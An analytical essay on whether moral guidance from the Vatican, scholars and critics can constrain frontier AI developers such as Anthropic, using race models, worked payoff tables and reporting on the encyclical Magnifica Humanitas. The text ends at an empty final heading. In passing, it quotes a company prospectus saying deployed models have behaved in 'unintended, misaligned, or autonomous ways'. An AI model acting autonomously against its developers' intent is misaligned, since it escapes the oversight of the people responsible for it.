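# Can outside moral guidance constrain frontier AI developers?

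## The question and the ways outside guidance could work

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, at the Vatican. An encyclical is a letter of formal teaching from the pope, among the most authoritative kinds of papal document, and this one was about artificial intelligence. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, spoke at the launch. In his speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said that every frontier AI lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named commercial survival, the need to keep up at the research frontier, geopolitics, and two "older, plainer" incentives, pride and ambition. He said that even well-intentioned people inside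 the labs would feel these pressures.

The remedy he proposed was people who stand outside those incentives. He asked religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments to look closely at the technology and push events in a better direction. He wanted "informed critics" who would tell the labs when they were failing, and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". (The Vatican's own copy, *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026), differs in small ways. In Anthropic's version Olah wants outsiders who "insist on safety", and those words are missing from the Vatican's.)

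The question is whether outside moral guidance can change what frontier AI developers build, release or refuse to do. Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside moral guidance is advice, teaching or criticism about right conduct from people who do not share in the company's profits and cannot give it orders. Guidance constrains a company when it makes the company choose a costlier option than it otherwise would have. This deliberately strict definition excludes companies that listen politely and then do what they had planned, as well as companies that adopt advice that costs them nothing.

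### What a developer decides, and the money involved

A frontier developer decides whether to train a new model, how large to make it and what to train it on. Once the model exists, the company can launch, delay, limit or withhold it. It also chooses who gets access (the public, paying businesses, a few vetted partners, a government) and which uses to forbid in its terms. These choices stay open after launch. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning from Anthropic to investors that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

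A great deal of money now depends on these choices. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its Nasdaq listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion by the close of the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. By the end of September, Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

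Holding a model back for a month would cost Anthropic only a fraction of that month's revenue, which averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter, because the older models would still sell. It would also lose the business of any customers who moved to a rival and stayed there. Nobody outside the company can estimate the total well. Financial Express reported that Anthropic tells investors its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. That statement presents as a business risk the same pressure to stay at the research frontier that Olah's speech described.

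On the day of the listing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Six months earlier Olah had said that people in the labs "will always be influenced by those incentives". The two statements can both be true, since a company can feel a pressure and still hold out against it. But Amodei's is a promise about future conduct, and if Olah is right, sincerity alone cannot guarantee it. Olah speaks from inside the same incentives. In June 2026 his fortune stood at just under $8 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Chris Olah?*

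### Five routes to a decision

The most direct way for outside guidance to work is for a pope or a philosopher to convince an executive that some act is wrong, so that the executive declines to do it. The executive must have the authority to decide, and must stay convinced after seeing what the company would lose. At Anthropic, a few people hold a lot of authority. The seven founders jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can settle an ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Shareholders do not vote on model launches, but the arrangement does protect the founders from investors who might punish them for acting on a moral objection.

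Employees can also act on their consciences, though they have less authority. They can object or resign, which hurts the company if it cannot easily replace them. One Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026, warning that people who build AI believed it could kill all humans by the end of the decade, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*. It is hard to guess whether the share sale made such protests more likely. Gulf News noted that it made thousands of employees millionaires. They can now better afford to quit on principle, but a public quarrel would also damage more of what they own.

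Outside guidance can also become part of a model's written values. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's published description of the values and behaviour it trains its Claude models to have, and an adviser who changed a line of it might affect millions of conversations. For this to work, the company has to accept the change, the training has to produce behaviour that matches the text, and the company has to keep the change when an important customer wants it removed. Training may not produce that match. Olah argued, as The Indian Express reported, that companies can shape a model like Claude but cannot control what it does. The first risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus, which Mint quotes, is that its models have already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

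Executives at several companies were seeking this kind of advice from leaders of various faiths in late October 2026, according to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026). By then, Anthropic had spent about a year in private talks with religious scholars, many of whom had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research. Such agreements may be reasonable for a company with trade secrets, but they make the advice a weaker constraint, because advisers who signed may be unable to tell the public in any detail which advice the company ignored.

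Reputation is a more commercial route. Critics persuade customers to buy elsewhere or talented recruits to work elsewhere, and the company changes course to win them back. For customer pressure to work, customers must find out what the company did, care enough to act, have an alternative, and account for enough of the company's income to matter. The New Republic reported that two business clients bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so their objections could matter more than those of a very large number of private users. Private users still matter, though. Anthropic told investors that people who try Claude on their own go on to press for it at work. The company does worry about its reputation. As Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), it listed Amodei's reputation among its risk factors, alongside the possibility of catastrophe for humanity.

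Outside guidance could also reach a developer through its investors. They share in the profits, so they are not outside voices in the sense defined above, but an outside voice can persuade them. (A religious order that owns shares is a borderline case.) This route needs investors who care about conduct and who have either votes or enough money that withholding it would raise the developer's cost of capital. Anthropic's structure both helps and hinders such investors. The company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority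 of the board. These arrangements let directors make a costly decision on moral grounds but do not oblige them to make any particular one.

Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A shareholder with a moral objection can therefore argue, publicise the objection or sell. Selling puts pressure on the company only if other people won't buy at the same price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public-benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic sold its shares above the expected range, and they closed 17% higher on the first day. The public-benefit duty may still have lowered the price, but it did not leave Anthropic short of buyers.

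The last route bypasses the company and appeals to lawmakers. Guidance has to convince voters or officials, they have to pass a binding rule, and somebody has to enforce it. This is slow, and companies can lobby against it, but a rule can cover every competitor at once, so no company is put at a disadvantage by behaving well. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, treated the agreement between the Vatican and Silicon Valley as a prompt for governments to act, and quoted Amodei's remark that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators voluntarily but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. On that reading, anyone urging slower development on moral grounds gains little from Anthropic's agreement unless they also persuade the other companies,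 or someone with power over them.

The routes differ in how much leverage they have, meaning the ability to impose consequences for refusal through, for example, a law, a vote, a contract, a strike or lost customers. Conscience and the model's written values work by persuasion, so a company that isn't persuaded may face no consequences. Customers, investors and lawmakers can impose them. Olah asked for voices, which have no leverage of their own. The pope cannot fine Anthropic or remove a director, but he can convince the people who decide or people who hold leverage over them.

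### How a model talks and whether the company releases it

Suppose a group of theologians persuades a developer that its chatbot should treat grieving users more gently. The company rewrites some guidance and adjusts the training. The change may do good, it costs little, and users may even like the product better. Now suppose the same theologians say that the company should not launch its next model at all. Complying would put revenue and market position at risk, and the company may gain only a clear conscience in return.

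Both requests are forms of moral influence, but success with the first is little evidence of success with the second. A company can take advice on a model's character for years without asking the advisers whether the model should exist. Olah's speech leaned towards the first, which demands less of a company. He most wanted the Church's voice on the duty to the global poor, human flourishing, and the nature of AI models. He did not list whether a lab should train or release its next system, although his closing request for critics was broad enough to include it.

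The two sometimes overlap. If a company trains a model to refuse a profitable kind of work, such as help with weapons, the model's values restrict its uses and the company loses sales. What matters is how much money the company loses, and training a model to refuse work can lose it a lot.

### Ethics washing and the independence of critics

Ethics washing means appearing concerned about ethics to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Commentators raised the charge almost immediately after the Vatican launch. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic ha chiesto la benedizione del Vaticano?* relayed a suggestion from Religion News Service that Olah's presence might be "pope washing". Tangermann's *Anthropic Cofounder Travels to Vatican, Tells Pope They're Finding "Unsettling" Things* complained that Anthropic was building technology it calls dangerous while asking for more oversight.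 Antena 3's *De ce a stat fondatorul Anthropic alături de Papa Leon* relayed an interview from The Guardian with Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame and co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board. Carozza favoured the dialogue but said Anthropic also had a commercial reason to take part, because associating with advocates of safety sets it apart from competitors such as Google and OpenAI, neither of which was on the stage.

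An appearance on a stage cannot settle the charge of washing, because washing is defined by conduct. The evidence that May was mixed. Anthropic was in talks to raise $30 billion, and a good reputation helps with fundraising. But a month earlier the Pentagon had shut it out of top classified AI work because of the limits it set on the use of its models, and washing is supposed to avoid that kind of loss. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered by AI labs alone* reports both facts.

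Washing becomes easier when critics lose their independence, and companies do try to influence their critics. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports that Olah read an advance copy of the encyclical, objected to its denial that AI systems have experiences, and proposed pulling out of the launch before deciding to take part. Hale (2026), in *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical*, adds from the same report that Olah's team privately lobbied the pope's advisers on the point. The pope kept the passage. But Punto Informatico, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic had suggested a neighbouring paragraph, which describes AI models as grown more than built. If both accounts are right, the Vatican accepted the company's description of the technology but rejected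 its objection about AI experience, so it was fairly independent of the company, though not completely insulated from its influence.

### Five questions for every case

To find out whether guidance constrained a company in a particular case, one has to ask:

1. What did someone ask of the company, and who asked?
2. What would it have cost the company to comply?
3. What did the company do?
4. Did the guidance come before the decision, and would a law, an incident or the market explain the decision just as well?
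5. Did the change last?

The first question excludes appeals so vague ("be responsible") that no company could refuse them. Whether a company has to give something up helps distinguish constraint from easy agreement. The third question is about conduct because a company's account of its own motives needs checking like any other claim. The fifth is included because a company can later abandon its promises.

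The fourth question is the hardest to answer because companies make these decisions in private and have reasons to slant their accounts afterwards. A company may tell the public that it acted on principle when it had no choice, or tell shareholders that a decision made on principle was prudent business. Different causes can also produce the same visible result. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, gives an example from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. The essay argues that outsiders could not easily distinguish this from a voluntary pause, since the models would be unavailable in either case.

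The order of events only partly shows whether guidance influenced a decision. Guidance that came after the decision cannot have caused it, but earlier guidance may also have had no effect, especially if a scandal and a threatened law arrived in the same month. Even when a developer is responding to a law, moral voices may have had an indirect influence by helping to bring that law about. It is then necessary to ask whether they influenced the lawmakers.

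Companies may also seek moral advice because they are already cautious. Vatican officials invited Anthropic because it already seemed to put ethics first, according to Hale, and Olah made the first approach to the religious scholars. If cautious companies seek out moral advice, companies with moral advisers will look more cautious than their rivals even if the advisers never change a decision. The strongest evidence of outside influence would be cases in which a company did something expensive that critics had specifically asked for, when no law required it and competitors in the same market did the opposite.

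## Why competition can defeat good intentions

A developer can agree with its critics and still refuse what they ask, because it expects a less scrupulous rival to profit from its restraint. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices that depend on other people's choices, have built several models of this problem. The models leave out most of what happens in a real company, but building one requires stating exactly what the companies want and fear, which makes it easier to see which moral appeals could change the outcome.

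### Teams that fear disaster and still cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

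A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, and the gain is larger when µ is small, because precautions then count for more in the score. How much the team cares about winning depends on e. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases reducing safety has made disaster more likely. The two effects balance when safety equals µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when safety is complete.

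In the model, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity. It rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero if there are only two teams and they halve their enmity. Every team already wants to avoid disaster, so telling them that it would be terrible adds nothing, but a critic might help a great deal by convincing them that they could live with a rival's success.

Customers, courts and regulators normally make unsafe products expensive to sell. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, argues that these pressures are weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and few rules apply. Competition then creates a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took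 care, but each expects to do better by taking less care. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. According to the paper, the most plausible reason they don't keep cutting safety to compete is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five factors that make a company more willing to take care, only some of which are matters of conscience. A company is more willing when it trusts the others to take care too, gains more if everyone does, loses less if it is the only one that does, gains less by exploiting careful rivals, and suffers more if everyone cuts corners.

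### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how conscience and competition together affect a lab's choice. Two equally matched labs each choose to be careful or fast. The prize, V, is how much more the winner earns than the loser. If both labs make the same choice, each wins half the time; otherwise, the fast lab wins with probability p. A fast lab also incurs a penalty, m, for its bad conscience and damaged reputation, measured in the same units as the prize.

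Going fast raises a lab's chance of winning from ½ to p against a careful rival, and from 1 − p to ½ against a fast one. The gain is p − ½ either way, so being careful is worthwhile only if m is at least (p − ½)V.

Let V be 100 and p be 0.8. The threshold is then 30. Suppose that a campaign by churches and ethicists raises m from 5 to 20. Both labs still go fast, and the campaign has only made them feel worse about it, since each now expects 30 where it used to expect 45. These are one lab's expected results after the campaign:

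| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab careful** | 50 | 20 |
| **Lab fast** | 60 | 30 |

The lab does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Yet both labs would prefer the top left corner, where each gets 50, to the bottom right, where each gets 30.

If the prize is only 50, the threshold is 15 and the same campaign succeeds. So an argument that works in a small market can fail in a large one, even when the same people make it. A company's refusal therefore doesn't show that the argument was bad or that the executives ignored it.

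A law can make up the shortfall. If the prize is again 100 and m is 20, a fine of 30 that regulators manage to impose half the time costs a fast lab 15 on average. Added to m, this brings the total to 35, which is enough to make both labs careful. Neither the fine nor conscience would have been enough alone, but an observer who saw conduct change after the law passed might give the law all the credit.

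*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: the preference for earlier profits, the danger that one lab's speed creates for others, and the contest for the prize. Moral guidance is best suited to addressing the second, because it can make a lab treat harm to other people as its own loss. In the paper's worked example, labs that do this still face pressure to compete for the prize.

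### "Someone worse would build it"

So far m has been the same whatever the rival does. But in practice, a company may feel less guilty about racing if its rival is already racing. It can tell itself that someone will build the dangerous system anyway, so it is better if people who care about safety build it. Askell and colleagues noted an extreme version, in which the winner of a race believes its system is worse than no system at all but releases it anyway, because it thinks a rival's release would be even worse. High enmity has a similar effect in *Racing to the Precipice*.

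Suppose that going fast lowers a lab's payoff by 35 when its rival is careful but by only 10 when its rival is fast, with the other numbers unchanged. If its rival is careful, the lab expects 50 from care and 45 from speed, so it stays careful. If its rival is fast, it expects 20 from care and 40 from speed, so it races. There are now two stable outcomes, both labs careful or both fast, because in either case neither lab would gain by changing its choice alone. Labs with identical consciences can reach either outcome. A lab will choose care only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too, so its choice depends on its confidence in its rival as much as on its conscience.

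An experiment gives this some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it added to that player's own risk of a setback. The main analysis covered 338 people. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose unsafe development, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe choices more likely, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players were not running AI companies, and the researchers found these patterns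 after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need confirming.

One reply to "someone worse would build it" is that the claim is often false, or at least convenient. It holds only if the rival is both worse and likely to succeed. If two labs say it about each other, and mean the same thing by "worse", at least one of them is wrong. Pride and ambition, which Olah counted among the pressures on every lab, give each lab a reason to think the other is wrong.

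Joining a race can also make it more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team raises the probability of disaster from one half to two thirds when µ = 1, enmity is full and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams in that version choose the same level of safety, so it can't show what would happen if the newcomer really were more careful than the others.

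A third reply is moral and doesn't depend on predictions. On this view, a company is responsible for what it does, even if another company would do the same thing. A lab that accepted this would count the full penalty of 35 even against a fast rival. Since that is above the threshold of 30, the lab would be careful whatever the rival did, and racing would no longer be stable. But if the lab excused itself from just over a seventh of the penalty, the remainder would be below the threshold again. The view is also hard to defend if the rival really is reckless and the careful lab could have prevented a disaster by staying ahead, because other people would be harmed so that the lab could keep its conscience clean.

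### Promises that depend on the rival

A lab that is afraid of being exploited can make a conditional promise to be careful if its rival is careful too. In the table above, where m is 20, each lab gets 50 if both make this promise and keep it. If the rival refuses, the lab goes fast and gets 30, the same as before, whereas an unconditional promise would have left it with 20. A conditional promise is therefore a much smaller request, and a company that has rejected an unconditional one may accept it.

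Keeping the promise is harder, because once the rival is careful, a lab can get 60 by cheating. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Safe development costs more and is slower, while unsafe development risks a disaster that would wipe out the unsafe developer's gains. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though the developers as a group would earn more from safety.

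Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to act safely. Some promised and kept their word, some promised and cheated, and some didn't promise. In the lower part of that range, the most successful developers acted safely with partners who had also promised, acted unsafely with anyone who hadn't, and punished cheats. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher down as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Results were similar when an outside institution punished the cheats.

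In this model, developers choose freely whether to make a promise but are penalized for breaking it. Most real promises by AI companies carry no such penalty, so the good result doesn't apply to them. The paper mentions damage to a promise-breaker's reputation as one possible penalty, which outside critics could inflict. The model also counts a disaster only as a loss to the developer that took the risk. It shows that unsafe development is best for the group when the risk is low, but that group doesn't include the public.

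Penalties work only if someone notices the breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper about agreements between countries, points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the point where everyone stopped. A promise that was safe to rely on in the first year may not be safe in the fourth unless monitoring improves.

Conditional promises are also easy to abuse. A company that offers to slow down if everybody else does can keep going at full speed as long as one competitor refuses. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's share-sale filing as taking roughly this position, and the company had earlier dropped a pledge to pause on its own. The offer may be sincere, but it becomes evidence of constraint only when the others accept and the company has to slow down. It also matters who decides whether the condition has been met. Askell and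 colleagues recall that OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to artificial general intelligence first. If OpenAI judges which rivals are safety-conscious, it can always decide that none qualifies.

### Journalists and critics as a penalty

A bad reputation costs a developer money when customers act on it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers, users and journalists without a government. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more to make. Users can buy everything, buy nothing, follow a careless news source that is right half the time, or pay to follow a good one that is right with probability q.

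If every user followed the good source, a safe developer would sell to a share q of them and an unsafe developer to a share 1 − q. Safety would then be more profitable as long as it cost less than 2q − 1 times the income from selling to everyone. A developer would accept safety costs of up to 80% of that income if reporting were 90% accurate (q = 0.9), but only up to 20% if it were 60% accurate. Critics who are often wrong therefore give a company little reason to behave well, even if everyone listens to them.

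In the full simulations, good reporting often kept developers safe, but this tended not to last, because once most products were safe, users stopped paying for information and bought everything. Unsafe developers then became more common, and users started checking again. In one version of the model, the system collapsed from 38.6% of the starting points that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried, with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to buy. Simulations with small populations and some random changes of strategy could recover from such a collapse.

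Critics have incentives too. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) added regulators to a similar model and let commentators decide whether to investigate. When commentators always reported the facts about developers, developers behaved safely without hard regulation. But when commentators had little to gain from being right or to lose from being wrong, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. A critic who is paid for attracting attention may therefore be a poor source of pressure on developers to behave safely.

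In the model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, an unsafe product hurts the person who uses it, so users have selfish reasons to listen. Many of the harms that worry moral critics of frontier AI would fall on other people, such as workers who lose their jobs or victims of an attack planned with the help of AI. Reputation could protect those people only if customers cared about them.

### How well the models fit real labs

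*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that a race between two identical players is a standard simplification, and that the real race may have many players. Real labs also differ in how far ahead they are, which affects whether moral guidance can sway them. If one lab is so far ahead that going fast would raise its chance of winning only from 80% to 90%, its threshold in the worked example falls from 30 to 10, and the campaign that failed before now succeeds. Critics should therefore expect more from a lab with a comfortable lead than from one with a rival just behind it. A lab that once listened to them may also stop listening when its lead shrinks.

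Winning may be worth less than it seems. Askell and colleagues conceded that being first is sometimes no advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If the winner earns 100 and the runner-up earns 60, the labs are competing for 40 and the threshold is 12. AI development may also have no end point. Labs that expect to deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because each can punish a betrayal later.

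Staff can add to what a lab loses by going fast. If a lab would lose 12 from researchers leaving and another 20 from conscience and reputation, the total passes the threshold of 30. Pressure from staff works best when researchers can move to a more careful lab. Once every lab is racing, those who object would have to leave the field to avoid taking part, and many may decide to stay.

Caution can also be profitable, because a bank or a hospital may pay more for a system it trusts. But customers pay for safety that they can see and that benefits them, which may differ from the safety that critics are asking for.

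Finally, companies may be partly exaggerating how much competition forces them to race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes developers who "wish, or claim to wish" to slow down but fear that others would overtake them. This claim is hard to check, and it helps the company that makes it by presenting a choice as a necessity. Saying it can also make it true, because a chief executive who announces that the company has to race gives rivals a reason to doubt that it will ever be careful. In the example with two stable outcomes, a lab needs to be 80% sure that its rival will be careful before it chooses to be careful itself. Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, but they found this implausible and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

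### Whether labs have to race

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slower pace. The paper examines when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government help. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

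If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If the danger is high, the firms don't both race all the time, because each would rather protect its future profits. In between, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Faster progress in safety and more patience about profits both make slowing down easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add that it would be easier still for firms that counted harm to society as well as their own losses. Moral guidance could therefore move firms out of a situation where racing is the only equilibrium.

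The result is awkward for an executive who says both that AI could cause a catastrophe and that competition leaves no choice, because in this model the second claim is true when the danger is small. The executive could answer that the rival underestimates the danger, that there are more than two companies, or that no company can see what the others are doing. The model supports the last answer, since slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product.

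Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about secrecy from Fudenberg and Koh. In their two-team example, with µ = 1 and full enmity, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the teams learn how capable they are. Their teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by reducing its safety precautions, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can react. Labs that release new models several times a year look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, unless one of them is about to take a lead that nobody could reverse.

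Even where racing is the only equilibrium, a lab can still choose not to race. In the first worked example, a careful lab facing a fast rival wins 20% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers its expected winnings by 30. A lab could accept that loss. If it says that it has to race, it means that it considers the loss too large, and people outside the company are entitled to ask how it reached that judgment and whether it has counted everyone who would be harmed.

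## What the Catholic Church has asked of AI developers

The Catholic Church was talking to technology companies about ethics long before Leo XIV wrote an encyclical on AI. One forum is the Minerva Dialogues, a series of private meetings where technology executives and engineers talk with theologians, philosophers and Church officials. Such a meeting may well change an executive's mind, but outsiders can't tell unless someone reports what the Church asked for and what the executive then did.

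The Church made a public request in February 2020, when the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The other original signatories were Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's Ministry of Innovation, according to Crux's *On AI, Leo XIV wants the Church to listen and to speak* (2025). The Call's six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Few companies would object to any of these, and each signatory can judge for itself whether its products meet them.

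OpenAI, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI the year before, but its signature committed only Microsoft. More organisations from industry, government, academia and civil society have joined since.

The Call is a voluntary public promise that no court or regulator can enforce. In the model of Han and colleagues, promises made developers safer because those who broke them were penalized. A company that breaks the Rome Call risks mainly embarrassment, and critics would first have to show that it had broken a principle as broad as "inclusion". Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the academy's president, said in May 2026 that the current debate about AI gave the Call "very strong confirmation", according to Rome Call for AI Ethics' *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). He may be right that the principles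 remain relevant, but that doesn't show that Microsoft or IBM has given up a product because of them.

### From good intentions to government policy

Early in 2025, the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education published a longer document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, as Super Express' *Papież Leon XIV o sztucznej inteligencji. Mówi o godności i przemocy!* notes. It covered education, health care, work, social relations and war, and warned against lethal autonomous weapons, according to the essay *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*. It also applied the principle of subsidiarity to AI, calling for several levels of society to share regulatory decisions. This old principle of Catholic social teaching holds that a higher authority should leave to a lower one whatever the lower one can do well.

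In June 2025 Leo, who had become pope that spring, sent a message to a Rome conference of AI experts and executives, Catholic News Service's *Pope* reported. In the text that the Holy See Press Office (2025) released, he quoted his predecessor Francis in calling AI "above all else a tool" and added that tools get much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them. On its own, that sentence might suggest that the Church's job was to improve executives' intentions.

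By November, Leo XIV was also addressing governments. At a conference on children and AI, he said that governments and international organisations had a responsibility to design policies that protect minors and update data-protection laws. Crux observed that he "did not get into specifics". In August 2026 he spoke about AI to the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose members had chosen human dignity and AI as the theme of their annual meeting. He called it "one of the defining questions of our age" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*).

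### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers against the owners of the new industrial machines. Letters from Leo, a newsletter that campaigns for the pope's views, notes the anniversary. *Magnifica Humanitas* is an encyclical, so it has more authority within the Church than *Antiqua et Nova*, a document from two Vatican departments. A Catholic legislator or a religious order that owns shares therefore has more reason to act on it, but it gives Leo no authority over OpenAI.

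The encyclical grew out of the pope's listening to scientists, engineers, political leaders, public officials, parents and teachers, according to a papal message quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes* (2026).

In paragraphs 71, 72 and 95, Leo treats technology companies as the highest power, a position that political thinkers usually give to the state. TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV* quotes him making a similar point, that AI tools are concentrated in the hands of large economic and technological players that the state struggles to control. If he is right, people who appeal to a company's conscience may succeed, but if the company refuses, they have no higher authority to turn to.

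In paragraph 106, Leo holds that the remedy requires law and independent oversight as well as ethics in the abstract. The two racing labs in the previous section give one reason he might be right, since when the prize was large, conscience made them careful only in combination with a fine. But Leo's own concern is who holds power, and his argument would apply even to a company with no competitors.

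He makes this clearer in paragraph 107, where he argues that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is. This argument applies directly to outsiders who hope to influence developers through a model's written values. Suppose that Anthropic accepted every change that a group of theologians proposed to Claude's constitution. Claude might become kinder and more honest, but Anthropic would still decide what the document contained and could remove the changes a year later. By the standard of paragraph 107, the problem would remain, because a few people would still decide Claude's morality.

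Leo's argument doesn't require developers to hand the job of writing a model's values to someone else. A developer could raise serious objections to doing that, since somebody has to write the values and the alternatives may be worse. A government might choose values that suited itself, and a public vote might produce something incoherent or cruel to a minority. But a company could go on drafting the values while an independent body had the power to inspect them and order changes. That would give outsiders some real control, and the company would have to give up more than it does in a consultation.

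In paragraph 110 Leo calls for "disarming" AI. At the launch he described the word as strong but "deliberately chosen". He was led to it by conversations with industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026). In this case, industry leaders seem to have influenced the pope by telling him their fears.

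Leo appeals to the developers themselves only in paragraph 111, after making the case for law and oversight in paragraph 106. He would not need both paragraphs if he expected either law or conscience to be enough. The order makes sense because law leaves a lot to conscience. Conscience is the only constraint until legislators act, and legislators cannot forbid a danger they haven't heard of. Developers usually hear of dangers first. Inspectors also depend to some extent on people inside the company who are willing to point out what is wrong.

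The appeal is nevertheless hard to test. AP summarised the encyclical as calling for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good instead of profit. Nearly every developer already says that it works for the common good, so a chief executive could sincerely agree with the appeal and change nothing. The encyclical explains why it stays general in a passage quoted by 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, which says that on many specific questions the Church does not claim to have the final word and encourages honest debate among experts. This is reasonable for a church that does not train models, but it leaves someone else to work out what "the common good" requires of, for example, a company deciding whether to release a model in March or in June.

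### The missing institutions

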